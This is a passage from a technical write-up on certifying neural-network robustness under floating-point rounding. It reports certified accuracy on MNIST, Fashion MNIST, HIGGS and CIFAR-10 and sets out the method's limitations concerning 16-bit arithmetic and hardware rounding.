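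| Dataset | Radius | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because the error bounds grow with the length of the input, while εK grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 image is about 200 times as long as the radius. For a network with the same hidden layers trained on handwritten characters, the ratio is only 35, and the loss was less than one point.

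The certifier also needs a value of K that rounding hasn't made too small. Murray computes an upper bound in float64 and adds an allowance for the rounding in that calculation. This takes about 20 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with tens of hours with exact fractions.

The method certifies nothing on networks that run entirely in 16-bit arithmetic, and it assumes that the hardware follows standard rounding rules. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, warn that a verifier that accounts for floating-point arithmetic can still miss outputs that occur on the machine running the network. They expect a practical solution to require strong assumptions about that machine. Murray's bounds hold regardless of the order in which a layer's products are added, which removes one common source of differences between machines. They don't yet cover operations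 that the hardware merges into one step, or accelerators with their own rounding behaviour.
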